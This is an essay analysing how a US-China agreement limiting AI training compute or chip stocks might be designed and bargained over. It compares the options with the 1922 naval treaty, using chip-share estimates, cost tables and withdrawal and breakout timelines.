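China would enter talks on a compute limit with far fewer chips than the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That gives China about 14 per cent of the American total. Japan found it hard to accept 60 per cent of the American battleship tonnage, so China would probably find a ratio based on current shares even harder to accept.

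China's answer would depend on whether the two countries chose an equal cap on each training run, equal quotas, or quotas proportional to the chips each already has.

### How many chips each country has

Neither government publishes a count of its country's AI chips, so outsiders estimate the number from sales, customs records and factory output. They convert chips of different designs into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

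*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it would have reached about 36 million by October 2026. Epoch AI's national shares would put about 26 million of those in the United States and 3.6 million in China.

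An estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, fits. The institute estimates that China can use 4.6 million H100 equivalents, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. About 1 million of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, which leaves 3.6 million in China. The close match is partly luck, because all these numbers are rough. The institute also puts the US lead in computing power for training at about 16 to 1, compared with 7.2 to 1 for all AI chips on Epoch AI's figures.

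Negotiators would have to choose how to measure compute, and the choice would change China's share, just as the treatment of half-built ships changed Japan's in 1921. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about an eighth when rented chips are counted as well.

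Smuggled chips would be especially awkward, because under Hughes's rule of existing strength China would have to admit to having them to claim a quota for them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total at the time.

### What each limit would cost

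The table applies the three designs to stocks of 26 million and 3.6 million H100 equivalents.

| Design | American limit | Chinese limit | Chips given up at once | American lead in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap on each training run | none on chips | none on chips | none | 7.2 to 1 at first, then free to change |
| Proportional quotas at present stocks | 26 million | 3.6 million | none | 7.2 to 1 |
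| Proportional quotas at half of present stocks | 13 million | 1.8 million | 13 million American, 1.8 million Chinese | 7.2 to 1 |
| Equal quotas at the Chinese level | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 22.4 million American | none |
| Equal quotas at the American level | 26 million | 26 million | none | none, once China has added 22.4 million |

An equal cap would end the United States' advantage in the size of its largest training runs. If each country put the same fraction of its chips into its biggest run, the American run would be 7.2 times larger. By Ho and colleagues' equation, that advantage adds very roughly 0.168 × ln 7.2, or about 0.33 points, on their scale of ability. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year, so the advantage equals about seven months of progress, or ten months if the American lead is 16 to 1.

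Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article adapted from a podcast. The similarity of the two figures suggests that an equal cap would remove much of the American lead, though it doesn't prove that compute explains the whole gap, because Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models. Under such a cap, China might find it harder to pull ahead than to catch up, since American developers could no longer train larger models for it to learn from.

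The United States would still have seven times as many chips as China for experiments and for running finished models. If training runs were capped at 10²⁵ FLOP, and ran at the speed in the European Commission's example, the United States could complete about 40,000 runs of that size a year and China about 5,600. Neither country needs that many, so most of the American advantage would be in running finished models.

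Proportional quotas would freeze the gap in chips, and both countries would give up future growth. China might not lose by this, because its share of the world's computing power could fall without quotas. The Institute for Progress forecasts that the computing power available to China will grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, a factor of about 1.9. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and the total stock has grown faster. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 in the year that China's grows by 1.9, China's share will fall from 10 per cent to between 6 and 8 per cent.

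Katō Tomosaburō likewise accepted the naval ratio because he expected Japan to do worse in an open race. A Chinese leader who believed the forecast could make the same argument, but would have to defend a ratio of 14 per cent.

Equal quotas at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up 86 per cent of its computing power. Replacing those chips would cost about $700 billion at about $31,000 per H100, the 2025 price implied by the draft agreement's figure for a 16-chip cluster. Equal quotas at the American level would let China catch up by spending the same amount, but American law bars it from buying the best chips, and its own factories would need years to make enough to fill the quota. Japan's 1934 demand for a common upper limit raised the same choice between cutting the larger fleets and letting the smaller one grow.

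### Would China refuse or cheat?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious target is China's supply of chips.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to welcome an agreement for two reasons. They argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else down because it is behind in both models and hardware. They also argue that China intends to cheat, because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear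 agreements.

Salib's prediction fits proportional quotas, which would hold China at about a seventh of American computing power. Dodge and Hochberg's prediction fits an equal cap, which would remove much of the American lead in models, while China would give up less.

Judging by the naval treaty, Salib's prediction seems too strong unless "permanently" is read literally. Japan accepted second place for nearly fifteen years from 1922 because it thought the alternative was worse. American pressure helped secure Japan's agreement in 1922 and again in 1930, but it also gave Katō Kanji's followers a grievance that they used to end the treaties. Throttling might likewise get China to sign a compute treaty, but it would not give the next Chinese government a reason to remain in it.

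Dodge and Hochberg are probably right that China would gain from slowing the leading state, but this does not mean that China would break an agreement. Japan had the same motive in 1922 and kept to its limit on battleships for as long as the treaty lasted.

Their warning about cheating is more serious. China's shortage of chips would do little to stop it from breaking an equal cap, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s, less than 3 per cent of the chips in China, for about 24 days. Cheating on a quota would take far more hardware, since China would have to hide 360,000 H100 equivalents to gain even a tenth on the United States.

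Dodge and Hochberg would deny China chips, cloud computing, software and skilled staff instead of negotiating. They cite estimates that the West's control over key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing these estimates. Their policy would slow China but put no limit on American developers, so it does not address the concerns of people who want a cap because they think the most advanced models are dangerous whoever trains them.

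R Street would accept talks but no binding limits, because other countries could use American restraint to catch up. It wants Washington and Beijing to discuss shared concerns, set up channels for use in a crisis and work towards a consensus on military AI. Its model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped the two sides communicate without limiting any weapons. It also wants engineers to take part in the talks. It complains that Beijing sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise to talks under President Biden, and that Trump then put his Treasury secretary in charge of the American side.

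Some supporters of a slowdown think the United States could safely go first. 80,000 Hours argues that a US pause need not give China the lead, because China keeps pace only with American help. The forecast from the Institute for Progress partly supports this, since American-designed chips would supply about 65 per cent of China's computing power in 2027. But stopping new sales would not remove the chips China already has, which are enough for many runs larger than any proposed cap.

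### What Chinese leaders have asked for

Chinese officials have called for international rules on AI without saying what share of computing power China would accept. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

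China has been more specific about American chip controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule restricting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its quotes from scholars reveal little about private disagreements.

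One second-hand remark suggests how Chinese experts might see a formal limit. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (May 2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The columnist doesn't name the counterpart, who might have been joking, but the reply resembles Kanji's fear that an agreement with a richer rival would leave that rival free to win by other means.

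### The talks up to December 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the September meeting they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead in technology. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. China's official account described no specific mechanism for doing so, according to EconoTimes,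 and Trump said at the same summit that he opposed global rules that might stifle AI.

None of these accounts mentions a limit on training compute or on either country's stock of chips. The talks had produced a means of communication and a statement about military use, which is roughly what R Street recommended. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

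Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Trade was their most urgent business because their tariff truce would expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### How the bargaining differs from 1921

The United States can outbuild China in AI chips by a wider margin than it could outbuild Japan in battleships. Japan's economy was then about 18 per cent the size of America's. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because export controls restrict what it most needs in order to grow. Epoch AI adds that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of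 Nvidia's by 2028.

This should make a limit more attractive to China but makes one less attractive to the United States. In 1921 all three of the largest naval powers wanted to spend less on ships, whereas private investors now pay for most American AI computing and the Trump administration wants them to build more. Hughes also had no way to close Japan's shipyards, but the United States can slow China's chip production without giving up anything comparable.

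The United States and China do have things to trade. Japan accepted its ratio in return for a freeze on Pacific bases, and an American government could offer to relax the November 2026 rule that ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. Rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, but about a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

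Rented computing shares one advantage with the freeze on bases, since the benefit would end with the agreement. If China left, American companies and their partners could cut off its access, whereas chips sold to China would stay there. But a concession that the United States can withdraw is worth less to China, which already seems wary of depending on American technology. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best chips they could buy with a licence, as China tried to develop its own.

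China could offer inspections and secure supplies of minerals. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November.

Neither government has protection like the Pacific, which made a smaller share safe for Japan because crossing it would have weakened an American fleet. Distance does not weaken an AI model, since its owner can use it against computers on another continent. A Chinese negotiator would therefore find it harder than Katō Tomosaburō did to persuade his colleagues that a smaller share, in this case 14 per cent, was enough.

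Private ownership adds another difficulty. The governments of 1921 owned the battleships they agreed to scrap. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Equal quotas at China's level would mean taking or disabling private property worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress would probably have to decide who bore the loss. Companies own many of China's chips too, but the Chinese government can overrule them more easily.

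An equal cap would cost companies less, since they could keep their chips and sell access to finished models. Some developers might support it. Salib notes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in September 2026. In the 1920s, by contrast, shipbuilders paid a lobbyist who worked against a naval agreement. But Nvidia and the cloud companies earn money from demand for more chips, so their interests may differ from the developers'.

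### Five years and four months

A state in second place might accept an unfavourable limit if it expected the limit to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes an equal cap on training compute that would last five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to work out how to know that larger training runs were safe. It would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering the risks of AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties had accepted no conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

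A party could leave earlier by giving four months' notice, but only because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest a large AI data centre has been built so far is about four months, and developers have planned larger ones that would take a year. If the notice period were longer than four months, the outsider might finish before the members were free to respond.

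The naval treaty required two years' notice, which suited ships that took three years or more to build. Finke notes that four months' notice is fairly short compared with other agreements, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86.

Finke gives the naval treaty a minimum duration of around 14 years, but then mistakenly writes that Japan gave notice at the end of "the 24-year period". The powers signed in February 1922, and the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936, nearly fifteen years after signing and a little over thirteen after it came into force. A power could also give notice before the minimum term was over, contrary to what Finke implies. Japan did so in December 1934, so that the treaty would end on the first date allowed.

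Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could threaten the members, partly because the naval treaty was relatively successful. But Japan left as soon as it was free to go. If it had stayed for 24 years, it would have chosen to remain for a decade after that point. The treaty's long life therefore shows the value of a fixed minimum term more than any lasting satisfaction with the ratio.

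A five-year term would partly answer Salib's objection, since second place would not be permanent. But an equal cap without quotas would let both countries keep adding chips. If their stocks only doubled each year, well below the recent rate, each would have 32 times as many chips after five years. Finke recognises that developers could use the time to prepare for larger runs. If American stocks grew faster than Chinese ones, China would be further behind in hardware when the agreement ended than when it signed.

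### Breakout with the chips already in place

Finke's four months would give much less protection against a member that already had the chips. Such a member could leave a cap on training runs and start a forbidden run the same day, whereas a state that left the 1922 treaty had to build new ships before it gained anything. *Yamato* did not enter service until almost five years after the limits expired.

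| Limit | What a state needs after leaving | Shortest likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship tonnage | a new ship | about three years |
| Quota on chips | more chips and a data centre | about four months, if it can get the chips |
| Cap on training runs | chips it already has | 24 days for 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s |

The notice period would not add much to these times, because the departing state could use it to prepare its data and software. Its rivals could prepare too, but that would only let them start their own runs at the same moment. For that reason, the 2025 draft agreement would make a departing state give up its larger clusters.

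An open race after the cap ended would favour the United States. Suppose each country put a tenth of its chips into one run of 10²⁷ FLOP and kept them all working together at the speed in the Commission's example. The American run would take about nine days and the Chinese run about 65. China would therefore have more to fear than the United States if either country openly left an equal cap. But if China left secretly, 65 days might be short enough for it to finish before anyone noticed.

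A longer notice period would better protect the remaining members from a rival that leaves, but it would also stop them from responding quickly to an outsider, which is the case Finke's figure is designed for. If all the countries with large numbers of chips joined, a longer period would make more sense, but it would still be hard to enforce while each country kept enough chips for a forbidden run.

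Quotas would slow breakout, especially if they left each country too few chips for a very large training run. Present stocks are far above that level, so quotas that low would require deep cuts. Quotas would also force negotiators to write down a share for each country, which is what made the naval ratio so hard for Japan to accept. An equal cap avoids that argument, but it leaves both countries able to break out within weeks.
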